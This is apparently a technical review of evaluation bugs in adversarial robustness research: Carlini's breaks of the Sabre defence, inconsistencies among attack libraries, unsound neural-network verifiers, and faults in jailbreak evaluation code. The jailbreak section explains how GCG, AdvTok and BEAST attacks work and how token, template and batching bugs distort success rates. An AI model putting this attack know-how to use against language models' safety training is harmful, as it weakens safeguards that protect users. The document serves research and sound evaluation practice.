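If the ten digits are equally common, the most common label's share is 10%, and no defence can have a higher expected accuracy on the grey image. (In the MNIST test set the digit 1 is slightly more common, which raises the limit to about 11%.) Making random choices doesn't help, because the limit holds however a defence divides its guesses among the ten labels. It applies to any defence, and the attack needs no gradient and no knowledge of the model. Any evaluation that reports 60% or 92.66% at this budget has missed this one-line attack.

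Nor was the argument new. Carlini had used it in his critique of DeepSec, whose authors tested budgets as large as 0.6.

The other impossible result was an accuracy that rose under attack. One row of a results table listed Sabre's accuracy as 83% on ordinary images and 94% on attacked ones. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under the best attack can never exceed ordinary accuracy. If both figures describe the same images, the model misclassified at least 11 in every 100 until the attack altered them. Both figures could be right if they came from different sets of images, for example if Diallo and Patras had attacked only images that the model already classified correctly. They instead replied that their defence removes noise from its inputs, which makes it more accurate. Carlini answered that, if so, an "attack" that returned every image unchanged would be stronger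 than the ones in the paper.

Published checklists and automated indicators, which a later section covers, can catch results like these and show that an evaluation has failed, but finding the cause requires examining the code.

### BPDA, or borrowing a gradient

The cause in Sabre's case was the misuse of Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in their 2018 work on gradient masking. BPDA is meant for defences that contain a step with no useful gradient.

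Suppose a defence first processes an image with a function p and then passes the result, z = p(x), to a classifier. By the chain rule of calculus, the gradient that an attacker needs is a product:

∇ₓL = (slope of p at x) · (gradient of L with respect to z)

If p rounds each pixel to one decimal place, its slope is zero, so the whole product is zero and PGD doesn't move from its starting point. The defence still isn't robust, because moving a pixel from 0.437 to just past 0.45 changes its rounded value from 0.4 to 0.5.

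BPDA uses the real p on the forward pass, when the program computes the model's answer. On the backward pass, when the program computes the gradient, BPDA replaces the slope of p with the slope of a smooth function that behaves roughly like p. For rounding, the usual substitute is the function that returns its input unchanged, whose slope is 1. The attack can then use the gradient to choose which way to move the pixel, and repeated small steps in that direction eventually cross the rounding threshold.

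BPDA's substitute function helps only if the true gradient is useless and the substitute is a close approximation. A filter that replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood, for example, already has a usable gradient. If an evaluator applies BPDA to it, with a function that returns its input unchanged as the substitute, the attack computes its steps as though there were no filter. It may then use its whole perturbation budget on fine dots that the filter smooths away, which makes the defence look stronger than it is.

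### Four releases of Sabre

Sabre's first public release had a similar bug. The evaluation code wrapped the defence's filtering step in BPDA although the step already had a usable gradient. Carlini reports in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* that robust accuracy fell to 0% when he removed the wrapper, changing only one line of code.

Diallo and Patras said that their first release had been incomplete and published new code, which added a rounding step that their paper had not described. In the lines that Carlini reprints, the code rounds pixels to whole numbers when the attacker's budget is above 0.08 and to one decimal place when it is smaller. The effect therefore depends heavily on the dataset. At the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, every pixel becomes either 0 or 1, which is a real obstacle for an attacker. A black pixel brightened to 0.3 goes back to black, and only greys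 between 0.2 and 0.8, mostly at the edges of pen strokes, can be pushed across the threshold.

Rounding to one decimal place helps much less on CIFAR-10, where the perturbation budget is about 0.031. If pixel values were spread evenly, an attacker could push roughly three in five across a rounding threshold, and each of those would change by 0.1 after rounding, about three times the permitted change.

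Rounding has a slope of zero, so the second release used a smooth approximation to supply a gradient, but that gradient had the wrong sign. True rounding never lowers its output when its input rises, and its approximation shouldn't either. If the slope has the wrong sign, an attack that tries to raise the loss will change the pixel in the direction that lowers it. Carlini again changed one line, adding a BPDA wrapper around the rounding step, and robust accuracy dropped below baseline levels. The evaluation of the first release had failed because it used BPDA, and the evaluation of the second because it didn't, so evaluators have to check the gradient of each component rather than always or never include the wrapper.

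When Carlini sent them this second attack, the authors said that the rounding needed a further adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. They supplied neither code nor a description of the change for six weeks, though he wrote to them six times. He published his findings on 6 May 2024, two weeks before the conference. Later that month the authors released a third version, with about 300 lines changed. Its discretisation step forces values onto a fixed set of levels, which makes the gradient zero, as in the rounding example above. Carlini commented out one line during the attack, and robust accuracy fell to 0% again.

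To attack the fourth release, Carlini had to reverse the direction of the attack's step. If a model's code returns a gradient with the wrong sign, every PGD step makes the image easier to classify, and changing the plus sign in the update to a minus sign fixes the attack. Such a bug could make accuracy rise under attack, but the code that produced the figures in the Sabre paper had a different bug, the unneeded wrapper. Carlini revised his account twice, most recently on 1 July 2024.

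| Release | Fault in the evaluation | Carlini's change |
|---|---|---|
| First | BPDA wrapper around a filter with a usable gradient | Remove the wrapper |
| Second | Rounding function whose gradient points the wrong way | Add a BPDA wrapper |
| Third | Discretisation that makes the gradient zero | Comment out one line during the attack |
| Fourth | Attack steps in the wrong direction | Reverse the step |

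### What counts as the published defence

The later releases included components that the paper had not described. Diallo and Patras argued that these were not fundamental to their method, and that a conference paper has no room for every detail. Carlini replied that if the rounding step isn't needed for security, the defence without it is the published defence, which scores 0%, and that if the step is needed, the paper should have described it.

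Part of the authors' account could be true. They may have had the rounding step in their private code and dropped it when tidying the program for release, which happens often enough. In that case the 0% would apply to a defence they never tested. But the paper's impossible results would remain, because the grey-image argument holds with or without rounding. So even in the authors' best case, there were two errors, one in the evaluation and one in the release.

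Carlini also asked the conference's program committee chairs for help getting the missing code, but several exchanges with them produced nothing new. Diallo and Patras' paper appears on pages 2901 to 2919 of the proceedings, and the conference does not seem to have issued a public correction.

### From single cases to the wider literature

Changing one line of the attack in Sabre's first release cut robust accuracy to 0%, with the defence, the trained model and the rest of the attack unchanged. This is about as close as this field comes to a controlled experiment, and it identifies the bug as the cause of the high score. Correct code would have shown before publication that the defence gave no protection against this attack. DeepSec's FGSM result lacks this kind of support, because Carlini's program and DeepSec's may differ in many lines, any of which could be responsible for the 36-point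 gap.

Neither case shows how common such errors are. Carlini examined four attacks and one defence in DeepSec and found a significant flaw in every one, but he had chosen them because their results seemed suspicious, so that rate should not be applied elsewhere. He told DeepSec's author that he had not checked the other defences. Sabre drew attention because its figures were impossible. If Sabre had reported 55% at a budget of 0.3, the same bug could have been in the code without anything in the paper to reveal it.

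Readers can tell that a result is wrong without knowing which error caused it. In his blog post, Carlini describes a defence paper that S&P had accepted the year before. According to the paper, attacks with a budget of 2.5 succeeded only about 30% of the time, on images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. A budget of 1 already lets an attacker swap any image for any other, so the evaluation must be wrong. But Carlini doesn't identify a faulty line of code for that paper, and the error could be in the attack, the units of the budget or the way the graph was drawn.

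The choice of auditor also affects which errors are found. By his own count, Carlini has broken more than 30 published defences, and someone who sets out to break defences will mostly find errors that made them look stronger. Errors can also make a defence look weaker. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* describes attack code that was supposed to keep each pixel within 8 brightness levels of its original value, out of 255, but let some changes reach 160, more than enough to turn any image solid grey. Once the code enforced the intended limit, the defence kept some of its robustness.

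## The same attack or verifier in different software libraries

Carlini could challenge DeepSec's attacks because other implementations of the same attacks gave different results. Several public libraries contain their own versions of the well-known attacks, so anyone who tests a defence has to choose among them. In the 1990s, the software researcher Les Hatton found a similar problem in scientific computing. He compared independently written programs for processing seismic data, and outputs that should have matched closely often agreed to only one or two significant figures.

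### How AttackBench compares implementations

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on image classifiers. The code came from six libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, AdvLib, ART, TorchAttacks and DeepRobust) and from the attacks' inventors, whose versions are called the originals below. The targets were five classifiers for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The paper reports a total of 815 experiments, although its breakdown adds up to 650.

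Nearly all the attacks ran with their default settings, and each was limited to 2,000 passes through the classifier per image. Forward and backward passes both count, so an attack that needs one of each per step gets 1,000 steps. The researchers enforced the cap without editing the attack code by wrapping each classifier in a program that counts passes. Once an attack reaches the cap, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish without crashing but can't improve. The wrapper also saves the smallest successful change found during the run, so code that returns the last image instead of the best one is not penalized.

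Some attacks search for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Others, such as PGD, need a fixed perturbation budget, so AttackBench runs them up to ten times per image. It halves the budget after a success and doubles it after a failure until it has one budget that succeeds and one that fails, then narrows the range between them. All runs on an image share the 2,000 passes.

### The optimality score

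An attack success rate at one budget can hide large differences at others. AttackBench therefore plots robust accuracy against the budget, from zero upwards. A stronger attack pulls this curve down sooner and leaves a smaller area under it. The reference curve uses, for each image, the smallest change that any of the tested implementations found. An attack's score on one classifier is:

optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

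Here ρ is the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the reference curve reaches zero. A is the area under the attack's curve between 0 and ε₀, and A* is the area under the reference curve.

Suppose a classifier labels four images correctly, so ρ = 1, and the smallest known changes that fool it have sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4. Then ε₀ = 4 and A* = 2.5, the average of the four sizes. Another attack needs changes of sizes 2, 2, 4 and 6. The 6 is above ε₀, so it counts as 4, and A = (2 + 2 + 4 + 4)/4 = 3. The score is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2.5), or 67%. At a budget of 2, both this attack and the reference fool the classifier on half the images, so a test at that budget alone would show no difference between them.

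The overall score is the average over all classifiers for a dataset. A score of 100% means no other tested implementation found a smaller change for any image, though a smaller one may exist.

### Where implementations of one attack disagree

The largest gaps involve APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The table also includes the basic iterative method (BIM), a simpler relative of PGD, and the one-step attack FGSM. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixel values, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares.

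| Attack | Dataset and norm | Higher score | Lower score | Difference identified in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 90.9% (original) | 25.6% (ART) | One random start or five |
| APGD | ImageNet, ℓ2 | 95.9% (AdvLib) | 36.2% (original) | Default loss |
| APGD | ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 97% (AdvLib) | 39.1% (original) | Default loss |
| BIM | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | About 88% (Foolbox) | 22.6% (ART) | None |
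| FGSM | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 62.9% (five libraries) | The same | None |

In the first row, ART's version starts its search from five random points by default, while the original starts from one. Extra starts normally strengthen an attack, because a search that fails from one point may succeed from another, but they can weaken it when the number of passes is capped. If each of the ten trials is meant to take 200 passes, five starts can raise that to 1,000 per trial, and the cap can end the run after two trials, before it reaches the small budgets. ART's version did fool the classifiers on 98.8% of images when changes of any size were allowed. Its low score therefore reflects a default poorly suited to AttackBench's rules, and that default would not hurt someone testing at a single budget with no cap.

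The number of starts may not be the whole explanation. Cinà and colleagues found the difference by reading the code, and they don't report running ART's version with a single start. On the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, ART's APGD scored 12% under the ℓ1 norm and the original scored 96%, but under the ℓ2 norm the scores were 95.8% and 97.9%. AttackBench's tables list the original as APGD-ℓ1, a variant made for the ℓ1 norm, and ART's as plain APGD, so the two programs may also use different methods under that norm.

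On ImageNet the original did badly. It uses the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks almost to nothing when a classifier is very confident. AdvLib defaults to the difference of logits ratio, which divides the gap between the classifier's score for the true label and its highest score for any other label by another gap between scores, so multiplying every score by ten leaves the loss unchanged. Both losses are legitimate choices, but a defence could look much more robust when tested with the original's default than with AdvLib's. A trial on CIFAR-10 would not have revealed this, because the two programs scored within about two points of each other there under both norms. Here too, the paper reports no run with the losses swapped.

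Some implementations of two other attacks, FAB and the Carlini-Wagner attack, lose points although their mathematics is correct. They need the gradient of the difference between two of the classifier's scores, and there are two ways to compute it:

∇(f₁ − f₂) = ∇f₁ − ∇f₂

The left side takes one backward pass and the right side takes two. Both give the same answer, but code that uses the right side reaches the cap sooner.

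The paper doesn't explain the BIM gap. ART's version made about 800 passes of each kind on average, so it didn't simply stop early. The gap could come from a bug or from another default, and as with DeepSec's FGSM, the scores alone aren't enough to determine which. Five libraries' independent versions of FGSM did get identical scores to the first decimal place on every CIFAR-10 classifier, as they should for an attack that consists of one short formula.

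Most of the top-ranked implementations were the originals or came from AdvLib or Foolbox. Rony is also an author of AdvLib, and members of the AttackBench team developed several of the highest-ranked attacks. They presumably knew the best settings for their own code, so a replication by another group would be useful.

### Crashes, and an attack that never starts

The introduction to *AttackBench* mentions five programming errors, and the results section describes three:

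- The original code for the Brendel-Bethge attack crashes unless its starting points fool the classifier on every image in the batch.
- DeepFool in TorchAttacks fails with an indexing error if an image's label equals the number of classes.
- Foolbox's version of the FMN attack for the ℓ0 norm, which counts changed pixels, tries to read past the end of an array and crashes.

These are clearly implementation bugs, but a crash is hard to miss. The paper also mentions alongside the errors that only AdvLib lets users set a different budget for each image, but the lack of this feature in the other libraries is not a mistake.

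The appendix contains what looks like a more dangerous fault. In the main CIFAR-10 runs, which processed 128 images at a time, APGD from TorchAttacks made one forward pass and no backward passes, so it never computed a gradient. It succeeded on 5.2% of images against the undefended classifier, presumably those the classifier already mislabeled. When the researchers ran one image at a time, the same attack tied for first place under the ℓ∞ norm, with a score of 98.5%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and the cause could be in TorchAttacks or in the way AttackBench's wrapper handles batches. In an ordinary evaluation, a researcher with this fault would see no error message and would report nearly 95% robust accuracy for a model with no defence.

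AttackBench's score also looks wrong in this case. The formula gives 0 to an attack that fools the classifier on no additional images, yet the table lists 66%. The figures may come from different runs, or the scoring code may have a bug. Until the cause is known, the scores of attacks with very low success rates are unreliable.

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) summarise the benchmark in *Evaluating the Evaluators* without adding experiments. They attribute many of the gaps to small details such as the number of restarts and the loss, and recommend checking an attack's code before relying on it. They also credit the 90.9% APGD score to AdvLib, but the first paper correctly credits it to the original implementation. The first paper's scores for individual classifiers average about 91% for the original and 81% for AdvLib.

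### Verifiers that return false proofs

Attacks give only an upper limit on robust accuracy. A verifier can give a lower limit, because it is a program that tries to prove that no permitted change alters the label:

f_y(x′) − f_i(x′) > 0 for every x′ within ε of x and every wrong label i

Here f_i is the classifier's score for label i, and y is the true label. The lower limit is the share of images with a proof. A verifier is sound if it never returns "verified" for an image that has an adversarial example. An unsound verifier, like a broken attack, makes a model look more robust than it is.

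Many verifiers start with the range of values each pixel may take and compute the range of possible outputs at each layer. If the margin between the true label and every other label stays above zero throughout the final range, the proof is complete. If the range is too wide to decide, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases. A bug that makes one range too narrow can produce a false proof.

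Such bugs are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer on difficult images. In the 2023 VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, the verifier Marabou returned "verified" for every problem in one set, and no other entrant could find a counterexample to any of them. The organisers later found that Marabou's result was unsound.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built problems with known answers to test verifiers. They trained 26 small networks to mislabel certain chosen points and to resist attack everywhere else. They then searched for the planted points with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, a widely used combination of attacks. The benchmark contains the 206 counterexamples that neither attack found. Because each problem has a known counterexample, any "verified" answer is wrong. Verifiers often run a quick attack before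 attempting a proof, and these points are meant to escape it.

Three of the tested verifiers gave wrong answers. On two networks with average-pooling layers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each returned false proofs for all ten planted problems when they split cases by the network's internal activations. When they split by input values instead, α,β-CROWN got seven of the ten wrong and NeuralSAT got four wrong. The 2023 version of Marabou returned false proofs for 29 of 30 problems on three other networks. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou returned no false proofs, but neither could run the two networks that accounted for 19 of the older Marabou's 29 wrong answers.

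The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from the same bug in auto_LiRPA, a library that both use to compute ranges. An average-pooling layer moves a window across a grid of numbers and replaces the contents of each window with their average. auto_LiRPA always treated the window as moving by exactly its own width, but in these networks it moved by a different distance, so the library computed ranges for the wrong calculation without warning. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Anyone who had checked α,β-CROWN against NeuralSAT on such a network could have mistaken their agreement for independent confirmation. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how it works with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, but the exact cause is unknown.

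A verifier that passes SoundnessBench may still be unsound. Zhou and colleagues planted bugs in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT that made the computed ranges too narrow. Depending on the network, they had to shrink the ranges by 26% to 50% before either verifier returned a false proof, so the benchmark could miss a bug that narrows them less.

In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built test problems whose robustness they could prove in advance. These tests exposed several numerical tolerance issues and an implementation bug in popular verifiers.

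### Proofs and rounding errors

Even a verifier with no coding mistakes can return a false proof. Verification methods are usually derived for exact real numbers, but computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0 if the computer works from left to right, but 1 if it does the subtraction first. Two libraries that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore give the same image slightly different scores.

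Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned these differences into adversarial examples. Their target was MIPVerify, a verifier that is designed to return either a proof or a counterexample for every problem. The method has three steps:

1. Darken an image until MIPVerify can only just prove it robust, so that a tiny further change in brightness would make the proof fail.
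2. Use MIPVerify to find the permitted variant of that image with the smallest margin.
3. Make random changes of at most 0.0000002 to the variant's pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, and keep those that reduce the margin in the software that actually runs the network.

They applied this to 32 images from MNIST and 32 from CIFAR-10, with five routines for computing a network's convolutional layers, which apply small filters across an image. Of the 320 attempts, 82 produced an adversarial example for an image that MIPVerify had "proved" robust. Although the network's weights were the same, 32 of 64 attempts succeeded with a fast routine that has relatively large rounding errors, compared with 8 of 64 with another routine on the same graphics processor.

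The effect on a published percentage is probably small, since Jia and Rinard had to move each image almost exactly onto the edge of what MIPVerify could prove, and few ordinary test images lie there. CROWN, a verifier that uses looser ranges, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones, so the looser ranges protected it in this test. Jia and Rinard could still make it give a false proof by designing a network for the purpose. Under the definition used here, the rounding problem is a bug if a paper guarantees robustness for the running software, but a stated limitation if the guarantee covers only exact arithmetic.

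More recent work extends these tests. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) plants network backdoors that depend on numerical precision or the order of operations, and argues that a practical verifier should allow for every possible order. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests general-purpose software verifiers on 912 neural network programs with known answers. About 3% of all verdicts were wrong. One verifier, CBMC, wrongly labeled 121 programs "unsafe", which makes the networks look worse than they are.

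### How a competition scores contradictory answers

VNN-COMP has changed its tests and rules in response to such problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a set of SoundnessBench problems that all had counterexamples, so a verifier that claimed to prove any of them probably had a bug. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150.

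The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. In earlier rounds, they accepted counterexamples that broke the problem's limits by up to a small tolerance, to allow for rounding. But relaxing the limits changes the problem, so one verifier could prove a network robust while another returned a counterexample, and both could count as correct. The input must now obey the limits exactly. If the network's output meets the conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the entrant still gets full points, but the organisers don't use that counterexample to penalise a rival's proof.

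Eight of the 13 programs in the main track had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample. Agate, an unfinished verifier, had 955, NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one and solved 3,164 problems. These totals include cases in which a program reported a counterexample without supplying a valid one, so they aren't counts of false proofs.

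## Correcting jailbreak evaluation code and measuring the change

Few researchers have fixed a fault in jailbreak code and then rerun the same attack on the same model with the same requests. *AdversariaLLM*, the largest attempt, provides a toolbox with corrected versions of 12 attacks. Its corrections raised the attack success rate (ASR). A second team, studying a different attack, published the ASR before and after repairing a chat template, and the repair lowered it.

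### Tokens that merge across a boundary

GCG and similar attacks can generate suffixes whose tokens no typed text would produce, so attack code tries to discard them. The usual filter converts each candidate suffix to text, tokenizes that text and checks that the result matches the original tokens.

The weakness of this filter is that it looks at the suffix alone. Take an invented tokenizer with single tokens for "sun", "flower" and "sunflower", and a harmless request that ends in the word "sun":

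1. The search tries the suffix "flower bed", made of the tokens "flower" and " bed". It measures how the model responds to "sun", "flower", " bed".
2. The filter converts the suffix to text and tokenizes it again. It gets "flower" and " bed" back, so the candidate passes.
3. A user types the request followed by the suffix. The text now ends in "sunflower bed", which the tokenizer splits into "sunflower" and " bed".

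The model receives two tokens where the search used three, and no typed text would produce the original three. The same thing can happen at the other end of the suffix, where it meets a space or newline from the chat template. *AdversariaLLM* catches both cases by tokenizing the whole conversation at once and rejecting the candidate if any token differs from those used in the search.

Its developers tested the new filter on 750,000 candidates from 3,000 GCG runs. It rejected 56.4% of them, compared with 54.7% for the filter in nanoGCG, a compact re-implementation of the attack, a gap the paper rounds to 2%. This means about 4% of the candidates that nanoGCG's filter accepted were impossible to type, and in some cases as many as 15%.

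The extra rejections affected 94% of the runs because a small error rate adds up over a long search. Each run had 250 candidates on average. If every candidate had an independent 1.7% chance of being an extra rejection, almost 99% of runs would contain at least one. An affected run didn't necessarily end with the wrong verdict.

Still, one bad candidate can affect later rounds, since GCG builds each round on the winner of the last. The effect on ASR depends on how the code tests the finished prompt. If the code passes the tokens straight to the model, it can count successes from token sequences that no text could produce, which inflates ASR. If it converts the prompt to text first, the model reads a prompt that the search never tested, and an attack that looked promising may fail, which makes ASR too low.

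### Templates and end-of-turn tokens

*AdversariaLLM* reports three kinds of fault in the model files it loads through Hugging Face's library. Some chat templates differed from the model developer's own. Some padding and end-of-turn tokens were wrong or missing. Some files gave the wrong context length (the amount of text a model can read at once), so the code trimmed long inputs inconsistently.

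An end-of-turn token marks the end of a message. The evaluation harness places it after the user's message, because without it the model may continue that message instead of answering. The harness also stops generation when the model produces this token. If the harness is set to stop on the wrong token, the model can continue past the end of its answer and generate another turn of the conversation, and the judge then scores that turn along with the answer.

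Where they could, the developers used a public collection of corrected templates. They set the special tokens and the handling of long inputs by hand for every model the toolbox supports. They also require users to choose the number format of the model's weights, because it can affect robustness and users could overlook a default.

### What the 28% figure measures

Together, the tokenization fixes gave ASR "up to 28% higher" on some models than existing code did, with the same model weights, requests and attack algorithms. The paper doesn't specify whether this means 28 percentage points or 28% of the original rate. If the original ASR was 50%, the first reading gives 78% and the second 64%.

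Percentage points seem more likely. In the GCG experiment on Llama 2 described earlier, Beyer and colleagues raised ASR from 63% to 91% by including a missing whitespace token in the target, a gain of exactly 28 points, or 44% in relative terms. The result plotted in *AdversariaLLM* is also for GCG on Llama 2, and whitespace errors are among the faults the paper lists. If the two papers report the same experiment, which is only a guess, the whitespace token rather than the stricter filter could account for the entire gain.

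The published comparison can't show how each fix affected ASR because it applies the filter, the whitespace correction and the end-of-turn tokens all at once. Separating their effects would require switching them on one at a time. It isn't certain that every fix raised ASR, since a filter that removes impossible successes should lower it in code that passes tokens directly to the model.

The plot covers one attack on one model, using the HarmBench requests that don't involve copyrighted text. A request counts as broken once any prompt found so far in the run has worked. This is a reasonable way to score a search, but it gives a higher rate than testing only the final prompt, so the rate isn't directly comparable with those in papers that test only the final prompt. "Some models" implies that the developers saw gains on other models too, but the paper doesn't report their size.

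### A template fix that lowered the success rate

Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, trained language models to resist AdvTok, an attack that changes how a request is split into tokens but not its wording. AdvTok relies on the kind of token sequence that *AdversariaLLM* filters out. Neither project is mistaken, because they assume different attackers. Someone with a model's weights can feed it any tokens they like, while a customer of an online chatbot can only send text.

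After submitting the paper, the team found two bugs in the public AdvTok code they had used for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The code generated answers without first opening the assistant's turn, so nothing in the prompt marked where the user's message ended and the model's answer began. The search also omitted a newline from the chat template.

The team corrected the template and reran every attack on every trained version of the model. When the 7-billion-parameter model without their training always chose its most likely next token, the correction lowered its ASR from 56.5% to 40%, a difference of 33 of the 200 test requests. The corrected rate has a margin of error of ±6.7 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance in which requests were selected.

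The template change may not account for all of the 16.5 points. In the corrected runs, Wolf and colleagues start the search from a random split of the request and use one search per request for both decoding settings. A different starting split can lead the search to a different prompt, and they don't report the effect of the template change alone.

The two defects may have worked against each other. The missing turn probably made the attack look stronger, because the model had learned to refuse in a format that included this signal to answer. The missing newline would tend to make the attack weaker, because the search was optimising for a slightly different prompt from the one the model normally receives. As in the invented example at the start, a moderate net change can hide larger errors in opposite directions.

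All the attack results in the main text come from the corrected code, but several analyses of the model's internal activity still use token sequences found by the old search. Wolf and colleagues identify those analyses in the appendix. The sample of answers they labelled by hand to check their judge also predates the fix, so the judge's error rate on answers from the corrected code is unknown.

### Rescoring the same answers

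The same paper contains a cleaner comparison, in which only the scoring of the answers changes. Some of the trained models occasionally produced degenerate text, such as one repeated token. The judge, Llama Guard 3, labelled 73% of these answers unsafe, against 16% of the others, although they contained nothing harmful. Wolf and colleagues therefore stopped counting degenerate answers as successful attacks. Under their fixed rule, an answer is degenerate if it has fewer than three words, if fewer than a fifth of its words are distinct, or if it is long but so repetitive that it compresses to less than a fifth of its length.

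This made little difference for most models, but it changed the result greatly for a few. One trained version of Llama 3.2 had an apparent ASR of 19% on harmful requests with no attack. The rate fell to 0.5% once the degenerate answers no longer counted.

Under BEAST, an attack that appends a suffix to the request, Google's Gemma 3 had an ASR of 46.5% without defensive training and 64% with it, so the defence seemed to have made the model easier to jailbreak. But 41% of the trained model's answers were degenerate, and without them its ASR was 24.5%. The corrected score suggests that the training roughly halved the attack's success.

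Whether the original scoring contained a bug is debatable. The program ran the judge as intended, but the judge gave bad verdicts on text unlike anything it was meant to assess. A broken model isn't a useful defence, and readers would want to know that two in five of its answers were gibberish. But the team set out to count harmful answers, which the first score did not measure.

### Batches of unequal length

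A graphics processor works most efficiently on several requests at once, arranged as a rectangular grid of tokens. If one request has 30 tokens and another has 50, the code adds 20 filler tokens to the shorter one, usually at the start. It must then number the positions of the real tokens correctly and make the model ignore the filler. If it gets either wrong, the model in effect receives a different input.

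Batching can change an answer even when the padding is right, because it can alter the rounding. If the two most likely first words have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can swap them, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different first word. But according to *AdversariaLLM*, ordinary batching code produces much larger differences than rounding should. The paper doesn't identify the cause, and its developers dealt with the problem by writing their own generation function.

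To test it, they had each model answer requests one at a time, always choosing the most likely token, and then answer the same requests in batches. They counted how many tokens matched before the first difference:

| Model | Ordinary batching: matching tokens | Replacement code: matching tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 23.05 | 40.95 |
| Zephyr R2D2 | 0.45 | 109.95 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 54.50 | 45.55 |
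| Qwen2 7B | 23.70 | 30.15 |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.30 | 52.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.50 | 52.85 |

The replacement did better on five of the six models and worse on Phi-3. The paper reports an average improvement by a factor of 2.12, but its column averages, 22.10 and 55.60, give a factor of 2.5. Excluding Zephyr R2D2 lowers the latter factor to about 1.7.

The table is also hard to reconcile with the 71% rate of identical answers given earlier for Llama 3.1 with the new code. If 71% of the answers had matched for 256 tokens, the average match would be at least 182 tokens instead of 53. Both figures could be right if many answers ended long before the 256-token limit, as refusals usually do, or if they came from different tests.

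*AdversariaLLM* does not report ASR before and after the batching fix, so the fix's effect on jailbreak results is unknown. The R2D2 row gives the most reason for concern. An average of 0.45 matching tokens means that at least 55% of the answers differed at the first token, and Wolf and colleagues cite evidence that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. People are also likely to use R2D2 in robustness tests, because the HarmBench team trained it to withstand attacks. A changed opening could turn a refusal into compliance or the reverse, and the table doesn't show which is more common.

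### Settings that have no effect

The bugs described so far mishandled text. A program can also accept a user's setting without applying it. The researcher specifies a temperature or a judge, sees no error, and reports a setting that the experiment never used.

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At 0, the model always takes the most likely one. On 7 May 2024, a developer of lm-evaluation-harness proposed a fix for a bug that kept the program from applying the user's temperature when it ran a model through the inference engine vLLM, according to EleutherAI's *Pull requests*, the project's list of code changes. Ten months later, the GitHub user SorenNumind (2025) reported a similar problem in vLLM itself, in *Temperature is ignored in vLLM 0.8.0/0.8.1*. The user tested a temperature of 10, far above normal use, at which earlier versions had reliably produced random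 text up to the length limit. This made the change in behaviour easy to see, but it would have been much less obvious at normal temperatures.

Neither page gives benchmark scores, but such a bug could considerably distort a jailbreak test. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 answers to each unchanged request at a temperature of 0.8 and measured an ASR of 50% with their stricter judge. If the software had ignored the setting and used 0, the 100 answers to each request would have been essentially identical, and the test would have missed every success that depended on sampling. If an engine instead replaced a requested 0 with a higher default, it would add random variation to an experiment that its author believes is repeatable.

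It is harder to tell whether a program ignored its seed, because two runs with the same seed can differ even when the program used it correctly. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, but according to its documentation, vLLM guarantees repeatable results only on the same hardware and the same version of the software. It doesn't guarantee them for a model running as an online server, where the way requests are grouped depends on when they arrive.

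A results file can also omit a setting that was turned on. In *Chat template not being used despite passing --apply_chat_template option*, juliafalcao (2024) reports turning on the chat template in lm-evaluation-harness for a model that had one, but the results file recorded no template. The harness may have sent the model plain text, which would make the score wrong, or used the template without recording it, which would make only the record wrong. A maintainer suggested looking at the saved prompts, which is the right way to tell which happened. EleutherAI's *Common pitfalls* describes an option that prints the first few prompts for this check. *AdversariaLLM* goes further and saves every token the model received at each step of an attack, including those from the system message and the template.

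The same check applies to system messages. *AdversariaLLM* points out that a model trained to resist attacks under one system message may look robust but overcautious with that message, and less robust and less overcautious with another. If the harness drops the message, the reported ASR is for a configuration that the defence's developers never intended for use.

### Ignored settings in Inspect AI

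The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes an unusually detailed change log for Inspect AI, its evaluation framework. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) describes several faults of this kind that the developers fixed in September and October 2026.

The most serious bug involved models run through Hugging Face's library. If an evaluation sent several requests at once, with different generation settings or even for different models, Inspect could run all of them with the model and settings of the first. Someone comparing two models in one session might have collected answers from only one. A researcher testing the effect of temperature could have found no effect because every request ran at the same temperature.

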